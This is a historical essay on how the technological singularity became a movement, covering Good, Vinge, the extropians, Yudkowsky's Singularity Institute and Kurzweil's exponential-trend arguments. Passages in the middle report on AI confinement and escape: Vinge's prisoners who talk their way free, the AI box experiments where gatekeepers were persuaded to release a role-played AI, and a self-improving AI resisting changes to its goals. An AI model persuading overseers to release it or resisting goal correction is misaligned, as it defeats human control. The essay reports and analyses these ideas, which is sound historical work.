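# How the technological singularity became a social movement: Kurzweil's books, the conferences and the promise of a benign outcome

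## What "singularity" meant before there was a movement, 1958 to 1993

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence speeds up change so much that people living before it cannot foresee human life after it, or at which human life turns into something else. Authors define it differently. A few mathematicians and a science fiction writer put forward the idea between the 1950s and early 1990s, partly as speculation and partly as a warning. Over the next two decades it gained organisations, donors, conferences and courses, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote popular books in which AI extends human life instead of ending it. By 2026 heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

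### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite. The function 1/x has one at zero. A quantity that grows over time has a singularity if it becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every two years is enormous after a century, but it is still finite at every date. A quantity that grows as 1/(c − t), where t is the time and c is a fixed date, does have a singularity, because it increases without limit as t approaches c. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter kept to this strict sense in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he defined a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time.

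Hutter took his example of how computing speed might grow without limit in a finite time from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the Singularity Institute, who published it in 1996. Suppose that each doubling of computing speed takes two years of research. If AIs as able as people do the research and run on the faster computers they develop, the first doubling takes two years and the second takes one, because the AIs now think twice as fast. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and infinitely many doublings fit inside them. Hutter thought that the laws of physics would probably rule out a true infinity, though computers could become vastly more powerful before they reached the limit.

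Physicists also use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, a region that light cannot leave. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at this singularity the laws of science "and our ability to predict the future would break down". Infinite growth is different from a failure of prediction. The curve 1/(c − t) goes to infinity as t approaches c, but anyone who knows the formula can predict every point before then.

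### Accelerating change before intelligent machines

The American historian Henry Adams drew a curve of accelerating progress half a century before anyone called it a singularity. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams derived a "law of acceleration" for technology as a whole in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought itself, and in 1909 he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

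The term comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as people know them.

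Ulam's sentence is not enough to credit von Neumann with the first theory of the singularity, as later writers do. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, did not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and did not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann's own published worry about acceleration was different. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay in Fortune, he wrote that the industrial revolution had depended on ever wider territory for its safety, and that the Earth had become too small and too poorly organised to keep providing it.

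Ulam also described how von Neumann made forecasts. Von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail and extrapolated from it by what Ulam called a sort of analytic continuation, which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical events.

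### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then in a paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

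Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good wrote that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

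An article in Gizmodo called Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof", but it lacks a necessary premise. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of ability, the second scores 150, and each later gain is half the previous one, giving 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but none ever passes 200. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this as the design problems get harder. Good gave no argument for that premise and wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

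He added a condition, that the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would thus depend on the machine itself to learn how to control it, which would leave them in a weak position if it were not docile. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage but stops just before this condition, although MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (until 2013 the Singularity Institute), exists to work on the problem that the condition raises.

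Good was both hopeful and fearful about ultraintelligent machines. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that this value might be positive or negative, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make it redundant. In a 1959 report he had said more bluntly that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

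### Vinge's forecast and the race he expected

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His first piece in print on the subject, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a column of about 900 words in the magazine Omni in January 1983. In it he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

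The singularity also troubled Vinge as a novelist. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In his own *Across Realtime*, the characters come out of a period of isolation outside time and find that the rest of humanity has vanished.

Vinge set out the argument at length in 1993, at a symposium in Ohio sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before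 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement over the preceding decades.

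Researchers disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. The computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on the question in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. Vinge wrote that the shortfall might then be a factor of ten billion. If this second minority was right, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and there might never be a singularity.

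Vinge was sure that the singularity would happen if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Even governments that understood and feared the threat would therefore press on. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or under built-in rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

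This part of the paper most influenced later argument, but Vinge doesn't explain why rivals could never make and keep an agreement. Fisher and Severini identify the desire for competitive advantage as the new element in his 1993 version. They observe that belief in a coming transformation creates this competitive pressure by itself. Anyone convinced that somebody will build the machine has a motive to build it first.

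Vinge was grim about the outcome. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and thought it might not be the most frightening. Human-level minds might survive as components of larger systems, some doing only signal processing. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. This is a little unfair, because Good had written about human redundancy, though Good did keep to a machine that serves people. Vinge thought such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

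In the best case Vinge described, people would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe. Even then, he wrote, a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI from scratch, but he concluded that he could not promise this, because amplified people might form a sinister elite and would keep an evolved taste for deadly competition. Vinge's paper thus already contains the two main promises of Kurzweil's later books, long life and union with machines, but as hopes he could not quite trust. He thought people could still choose some of the initial conditions, since they would be the ones to start the process, even if nobody yet knew which choices were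 right.

### Three meanings

Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate when the singularity would happen, Good's mechanism to explain its speed, and the black hole to describe what lies beyond it. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky separated these ideas into three schools of thought. *Accelerating change* is the claim that technology advances along a smooth and usually exponential curve, so forecasters can roughly predict when new inventions will arrive. *Unpredictability*, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon after the boundary of a black hole, is the claim that people cannot foresee what minds better than their own will do. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's chain of machines that design better machines.

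Yudkowsky argued that the three claims do not support one another and that they conflict when stated strongly. Kurzweil, for example, extends his trends past the arrival of superhuman machines. If he can do that, the future beyond that point is at least partly predictable, and an intelligence explosion would break the trend. A person can still hold all three, as Vinge did, by expecting a smooth curve up to the event and something else afterwards. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Decades of data on computer chips are relevant to accelerating change but don't show whether the gains of a self-improving machine would grow or dwindle.

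Vinge said in the 2001 interview that von Neumann's notion was not quite his own, because he saw the cause of the singularity as technology creating something smarter than humans. According to a page at Elon University, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". One participant in an online debate, collected under the title *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, thought this went too far. The participant argued that people might be to such minds as ants are to people, but could still draw some simple and correct conclusions about how those minds would behave.

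The meaning of "singularity" had begun to blur before 1993. In a story in the April 1989 issue of the magazine Analog, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Marc Stiegler credited Vinge with the idea of a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This definition left out superhuman intelligence. Fisher and Severini report that the researcher Anders Sandberg had counted nine overlapping theories of the singularity by 2013. They consider the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and the merger of human biology with machine intelligence among the most consequential.

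### The marks of a social movement

A social movement is a network of people and organisations with a shared identity who act together, over years, for or against some change. A historian can look for evidence of each part of that definition. People who share an identity have a name for themselves, and members of a network know one another through meetings, mailing lists or newsletters. Organisations have officers, addresses, donors and budgets. When people act together over years, the same people come back the next year to do more.

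In 1993 the singularity had texts and readers but very little else that makes up a social movement. Good had remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and nearly thirty years later Vinge still named science fiction writers as perhaps the first to feel the idea's impact. In his bibliography, Vinge asked for help finding where Good had published a moral rule that Vinge remembered from the 1960s. A space agency and an aerospace institute sponsored his talk, and neither existed to promote or prevent a singularity. His paper proposed research projects in ordinary computer science departments and did not ask readers to join anything.

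Fisher and Severini date singularitarianism as a self-conscious movement to the early 1980s and 1990s. The 1980s date seems too early, since their evidence from that decade is Vinge's column, which does not show that a movement existed. There were some enthusiasts by the end of the period. In spring 1994 the magazine Science Fiction Eye mocked an "illness" whose sufferers talked excitedly about the singularity and thought it pointless to work in doomed industries such as microelectronics. The nearest thing to an organised group was the extropians, a mainly Californian circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Hutter wrote in 2012 that the Internet had helped an initially small community form around the idea, which had become widely popular only in the preceding decade.

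## The first groups: extropians, mailing lists and the Singularity Institute, 1988 to 2005

The extropians started in 1988 with the magazine Extropy, whose first issue was published by the philosopher Max More and the legal scholar Tom W. Bell, who used the name Tom Morrow. In the early 1990s they founded the Extropy Institute in California. It ran an email list and, from 1994, held conferences called Extro. On the list, readers of Vinge, Moravec and Drexler could argue with one another daily, and occasionally with the writers themselves.

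*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians are people who want to increase it. More described their philosophy as one "brand" of transhumanism, and its politics set it apart from the others. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, extropian doctrine ruled out socialist members, and most extropians wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of any political view. It started the Journal of Transhumanism and held a yearly conference, TransVision.

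### What the list argued about

In September 1998 members of the extropians list debated the singularity with Vinge for two weeks. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes posts by the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the Australian writer Damien Broderick. Hanson and More both disputed Vinge's claims about timing. Vinge referred More to an answer he had already given Bostrom, about devices that run simulations faster than people can. Hanson complained about this reply in a message that Finney (1998) quoted.

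Members also disagreed about physics. One suggested that an exploding intelligence might move into subatomic scales and "hyperspace dimensions". Robert Bradbury (2001) replied in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* that he disliked "magic physics", meaning engineering with no known example.

The argument about danger was more bitter. The sociologist James Hughes wrote that extropians generally dismissed catastrophic risks as easy to fix or worth accepting for the rewards, because most of them had adopted a "millennial apocalyptic" belief in the singularity. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, called the phrase prejudicial and unjustified. Hughes had a point about some members of the list, but others had already made the same complaint there. In January 2001 Charlie Stross warned that people who insist new technology is always beneficial would fool no one and look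 like idiots. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, agreed, and added that some list members could calmly contemplate events that would horrify most people. His example was Yudkowsky, who had often said that humanity's ultimate fate did not matter so long as it survived long enough to produce a superintelligence.

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an extropian, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity, but he did little with it. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, later asked for ownership of the word, and Plus gave it to him.

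Yudkowsky first came across the idea of the singularity in a paragraph by Vinge. He wrote his own essay on it, "Staring into the Singularity", in November 1996, when he was seventeen. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he started an email list for singularitarians in March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he published one document on who singularitarians were and another on what they should do.

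*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Yudkowsky graded this work, counting helping when an opportunity came up as 25 per cent, looking for opportunities as 50 per cent, and planning and creating them as 80 per cent. By this standard, most of the readers Vinge had gathered since 1983 were not singularitarians.

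Two of the other conditions in the definition were meant to exclude certain people. Singularitarians had to treat the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, "by pressing a button". They could have religious motives but should mention them at most once, because Yudkowsky expected that going public would attract "a lot of loonies". Singularitarians also had to be willing to share everyone else's fate. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind, even if that person was trying to cause a singularity.

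The remaining principles described what most members believed, including that the singularity might bring endless growth and life for every human being. No member had authority over another, so one who gave a million dollars to another's project was pursuing her own goal and could expect no gratitude. Singularitarians should not try to ban technologies, even ones they feared. Yudkowsky compared banning them to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, and he thought a law against nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, would prepare the way for a law against AI.

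He also argued that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible". Sooner or later, he wrote, somebody will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. He preferred a superintelligence because it can have a conscience. Delay would not remove the choice, and in the meantime people would die of old age. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted to keep them from dying. He argued that enforcing a long delay would push the work into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

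The argument is weakest in assuming that a superintelligence able to have a conscience will have one. If it does not, creating it before the superweapon saves nobody. Yudkowsky accepted even this, writing that if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that all humanity could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Fehlinger had therefore described him fairly accurately. The early activists promised endless life, but their case for haste did not depend on people surviving.

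### The plan and the institute

The second document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), was a practical programme of about 400 kilobytes for building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time. The plan treated Good's intelligence explosion as an engineering project. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could sterilise the Earth. He wanted AI researchers to race against nanotechnology, whereas Vinge had expected countries to race one another to superhuman machines.

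He thought that no single project could afford to write a whole mind. Volunteers would therefore develop the core of the AI as open-source software. It would begin as an intelligent debugger, and companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper. The profits would create an industry that would do much of the remaining work.

Yudkowsky's list of people the movement needed included rich singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, chief executives attracted by its glamour, and politicians who would not interfere. He hoped there would be no fad television programmes about the singularity, and thought the project could move to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would pay one or two developers at first and perhaps a couple of dozen staff later. He expected most of its money to come from Silicon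 Valley millionaires, since even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors.

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2010 magazine article, names Tyler Emerson as the co-founder, but Emerson joined in March 2004 as executive director. Within weeks of founding the institute, Yudkowsky declared large parts of its plan obsolete because he now thought that a small private team could design a seed AI with far fewer resources, so the project needed neither open-source volunteers nor a new industry.

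Much of the institute's early activity took place on another email list, SL4, which had opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future someone can discuss calmly. Maisonneuve describes the institute in this period as essentially that list, with a small number of subscribers from transhumanist and extropian groups and a few AI researchers.

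The institute could take tax-deductible donations from April 2001, but it remained tiny. *SIAI—An Examination*, an analysis of its tax filings, lists a short form, the 990-EZ, for each year from 2002 to 2004. Only charities with annual receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000 could then use this form. The grants the institute paid in those three years went to Yudkowsky for his own work.

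### Why Yudkowsky turned to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligence would be supremely ethical and therefore kind. The *Timeline* places his change of mind between 2000 and 2003. It had begun by 18 April 2001, less than nine months after the institute's founding, when he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on how to build a self-improving AI whose goals remain good for people. The next day he revised the *Principles*. The revised text calls for creating the singularity as fast as possible, and a few paragraphs away he admits that he no longer knows whether superintelligence implies love.

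Yudkowsky's writing in January 2000 was about speed. The institute's tax forms give its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the *Timeline* dates this mission to the founding, but the earliest filing in *SIAI—An Examination* is from 2002, after the change.

His argument that a self-improving AI is dangerous by default starts from the observation that any superintelligence will serve some goals. If people have no place in those goals, the machine has no reason to spare them, and they may end up as what Yudkowsky called "spare atoms". Maisonneuve gives the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It could turn the matter in human bodies into paperclips without hating anyone.

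Yudkowsky later argued on his website that a machine clever enough to rewrite itself would not see its goal as foolish and choose a better one, because a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the motives it started with. In a story Singularitarians used to explain this, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. Likewise, the paperclip machine would refuse a change to its goal, since fewer paperclips would result. The goals of the first self-improving mind might therefore decide the whole future, and almost all the useful work has to come before anyone switches it on.

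Maisonneuve objects that Gandhi's pacifism came from a life among other people and was not an initial setting. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that programmers can simply install good values, but it does not answer the claim about keeping values, and the danger is greater if values are hard to install. That claim does assume that the machine has definite goals and can foresee how changing itself would affect them. Yudkowsky had no formal theory of such a mind, and he named developing such a theory as his long-term research programme.

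Yudkowsky also tried to show that confining a superintelligent AI would not keep it under control, as Vinge had argued with his story of quick-witted prisoners and slow masters. In the "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who had decided not to release it. Nathan Russell let the AI out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same that July. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could examine what had persuaded the gatekeepers. Two games within one small community are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they show that someone who firmly intends to refuse can still be persuaded.

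Yudkowsky's notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* announced that the institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. He still opposed giving up the technology. In 2004 he proposed a goal for a Friendly AI, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly to do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

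### How the lists greeted Kurzweil

In February 2001 Kurzweil opened a website, KurzweilAI.net, with a summary of his planned book *The Singularity Is Near*. He told readers that "you" would get $40 trillion by understanding it, and explained at the end that he meant "you" in the plural. The money would come from share prices, which he thought should triple once investors grasped exponential growth. Finney told the extropians list that the opening had hooked him and that it was "a pretty good essay anyway". J. R. Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, reposted the whole text in case it disappeared from the Internet. Michael Butler (2001), in *Stand-Ins*, was less impressed by the site's animated characters. He found them fidgety and thought they looked creepy when they stopped smiling, though he had not seen Ramona, the site's hostess, do so.

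The most telling reaction came from someone outside the list, Fehlinger's friend Michael Goldfarb. Fehlinger had been trying for years to interest friends in the singularity. In 1999 he lent out books by Kurzweil and Moravec and got a tepid response, and nobody took to Yudkowsky's essays, which Fehlinger thought fabulous. The new text appealed to Goldfarb at once, and Fehlinger (2001) passed his reply on to the list in *Kurzweil has street cred, it seems*. Goldfarb was glad to read "carefully thought-out optimism instead of the usual dystopia stuff". He had once operated Kurzweil's text-scanning machines and already respected him as an inventor. But he doubted that events would go so smoothly, and thought Kurzweil had ignored conflict between rich and poor and between science and religion.

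Fehlinger was uneasy too. He had heard Kurzweil point out in a speech that the Great Depression was barely a glitch on a graph of American output. On a long enough graph, Fehlinger wrote, a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity might also look like a glitch. His account covers only a few friends, but it includes an early version of how later writers explain Kurzweil's success, which is that his message was short and hopeful and he was already famous for something else.

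Yudkowsky was defending Vinge's meaning of "singularity" before Kurzweil's essay appeared. In a letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal in March 2000, which he reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), he complained that people now used the word for any graph that goes to infinity. World population, for example, fits a curve that becomes infinite in 2029, but this has nothing to do with minds greater than human ones.

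By June 2002 Yudkowsky had watched Kurzweil debate Vinge, had questioned Kurzweil himself at a conference, and had lost patience. Goertzel had suggested that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". Kurzweil argued that the singularity was inevitable, but if it depends on what people do, it might fail or go wrong. When Yudkowsky had asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil had answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to stay on course.

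The criticism that Kurzweil was passive seems right for 2002, but the charge that he was selling "ordinary technological progress" is too strong. In the 2001 text he had imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who do a millennium's work in a year and use it to make themselves more intelligent still. This is recognisably Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, although Kurzweil fitted it to a smooth curve.

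Yudkowsky conceded that Kurzweil was probably useful, because people who liked Kurzweil's "safe, sanitized" version of the singularity might search for the word online and find the Singularity Institute. But he refused to help spread a picture he considered attractive and untrue. He concluded that Kurzweil was a man with an idea, while the members of SL4 were "people with a cause".

### The network in 2005

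The two camps grew closer within a few years. Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute and later joined its board, which let the activists draw on his reputation and contacts. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Yudkowsky had always expected to find his donors. It gave talks that year at Stanford University and at a life-extension conference, and in July it sponsored the TransVision conference in Caracas.

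The network was still small. The World Transhumanist Association had about six thousand members by 2010, according to Maisonneuve, but membership required little effort compared with what Yudkowsky asked of a singularitarian. The groups also shared members and directors, so adding up their memberships would count some people more than once. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006 and declared its mission essentially complete.

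The Singularity Institute's finances are a better sign of the change. It filed the full tax form for the first time for 2005. On 20 December that year it opened an appeal, with the investor Peter Thiel leading an offer to match donations up to $100,000. Its total receipts in each of the previous three years had been no more than that.

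## Kurzweil's argument from exponential trends, 1990 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil was an inventor before he was a forecaster. Honigmann (2024) recounts in the Spectator that by 1993 he had pioneered optical character recognition, which turns images of printed pages into text a computer can process, and synthesisers that closely imitated real instruments. His honours include the National Medal of Technology and a place in the National Inventors Hall of Fame. In *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, Kurzweil (2020) wrote that his forecasting grew out of this work. He argued that most inventors fail because they finish at the wrong time, even if the invention works. A project takes years, and by the end the market and the available parts have changed. He therefore tracked how fast computers, storage and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the world in which he would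 sell them.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil used the same method to forecast the 1990s and early 2000s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) mentions his forecast that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. Kurzweil's book ended with machines matching human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050, and he later said he had found it difficult to see past that event. He began to describe life after it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

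*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out the general theory behind the dates, with equations. The complete essay went online on 7 March 2001, according to a 2004 reprint under the same title in a volume on Alan Turing. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) expanded the essay into a book of 652 pages, with one chapter on computer hardware, one on copying the brain's methods and a long one replying to critics. By then Kurzweil had narrowed the thirty-year range he gave in 1990 to two dates, 2029 for a machine that could pass for human in conversation and 2045 for the singularity.

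### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thought that most forecasters wrongly assume the present pace of change will continue, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight. He called this the "intuitive linear view". In the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years without the public noticing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everybody noticed.

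His other favourite example was the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that reading the genome at the existing speed would take thousands of years, but the project finished within its planned fifteen. Kurzweil told the online magazine Edge that the speed had doubled every year and that scientists did most of the work in the last year. If output doubles every year for fifteen years, the total is 32,767 times the first year's output, and slightly more than half of it comes in the final year.

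Kurzweil explained such curves with the law of accelerating returns, which rests on feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them by hand. By about 2000, a designer chose the high-level parameters, and computers worked out twelve levels of detail below them. Kurzweil added a second kind of feedback, through investment. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

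Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each method of solving a problem, which he called a paradigm, follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off as it approaches its limit. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum. By then transistors already had a niche market in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. Kurzweil argued that such replacements happen regularly, because investors and researchers look for a successor as soon as they see a method nearing its limit. He called the overall exponential curve "a cascade of S-curves". Fisher and Severini see this distinction between one technology and the succession of technologies as Kurzweil's addition to Vinge's argument.

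Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each gave for $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the last of which is the only one Moore's law covers. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional chips, probably using carbon nanotubes, would take over.

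The graph is good evidence that computing became cheaper for a century, through several changes of technology, but weaker evidence that this will continue. A cascade of S-curves is exponential only if new methods arrive at regular intervals and each raises the limit by roughly the same factor. The graph shows only four changeovers between five paradigms, all in one industry. The feedback explains why engineers look for a successor, but that successor must also be physically possible and cheap to build.

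Kurzweil extended the law beyond computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. Once DNA recorded the results of evolution, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took only tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* evolved in hundreds of thousands of years. Fire, stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, the printing press took about a century to spread, and the World Wide Web a few years. In the 2005 book he divided the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and an epoch in which "the universe wakes up". In this last epoch, as Fisher and Severini recount, intelligence spreads from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

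Kurzweil argued that "order", which he defined as information that fits a purpose, increases through all six epochs. In the evolution of living things the purpose is survival, and in a program that picks shares it is making money. The definition works for one problem at a time, but it gives no common unit for comparing a body plan with a printing press, so no measurement supports the claim that order grows exponentially across all of history. Measurements do exist for computing, where engineers can count calculations per dollar.

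### Exponential, double exponential and infinite growth

Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge increases at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = aW, with the solution W = W₀e^(at),

where a is a constant and W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.

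He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, in proportion to e^(bt). Knowledge now increases in proportion to all the computing power in use, so

dW/dt = ae^(bt)W, with the solution W = W₀ exp[(a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)].

Here the exponent grows exponentially, so the growth is double exponential. Kurzweil also called his printed solution double exponential, but it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t². Although this function grows faster than any exponential, its growth rate rises only linearly, which is too slow for double exponential growth.

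The slip does not affect his forecasts, which come from a separate formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines. In that formula, $1,000 in year y buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. This is a true double exponential, with a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

Even a double exponential is finite at every date. Growth to infinity in a finite time requires something like dW/dt = kW², where the growth rate rises in proportion to what has already accumulated. The solution, W = 1/(k(c − t)), has a mathematical singularity at the date c. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents of a singularity claim only exponential growth. Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and wrote that the change would look like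 a rupture only to people with present-day minds. No point on his curve therefore marks the singularity, and he had to choose a date by some other means.

The model is also sensitive to its first assumption, that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil called this conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But if V were proportional to W², knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, and if V were proportional to the square root of W, knowledge would grow only as t². Growth is exponential only when the power is exactly one. Since Kurzweil had no measurements of W, his equations restate the historical trend and are not independent evidence for it.

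### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

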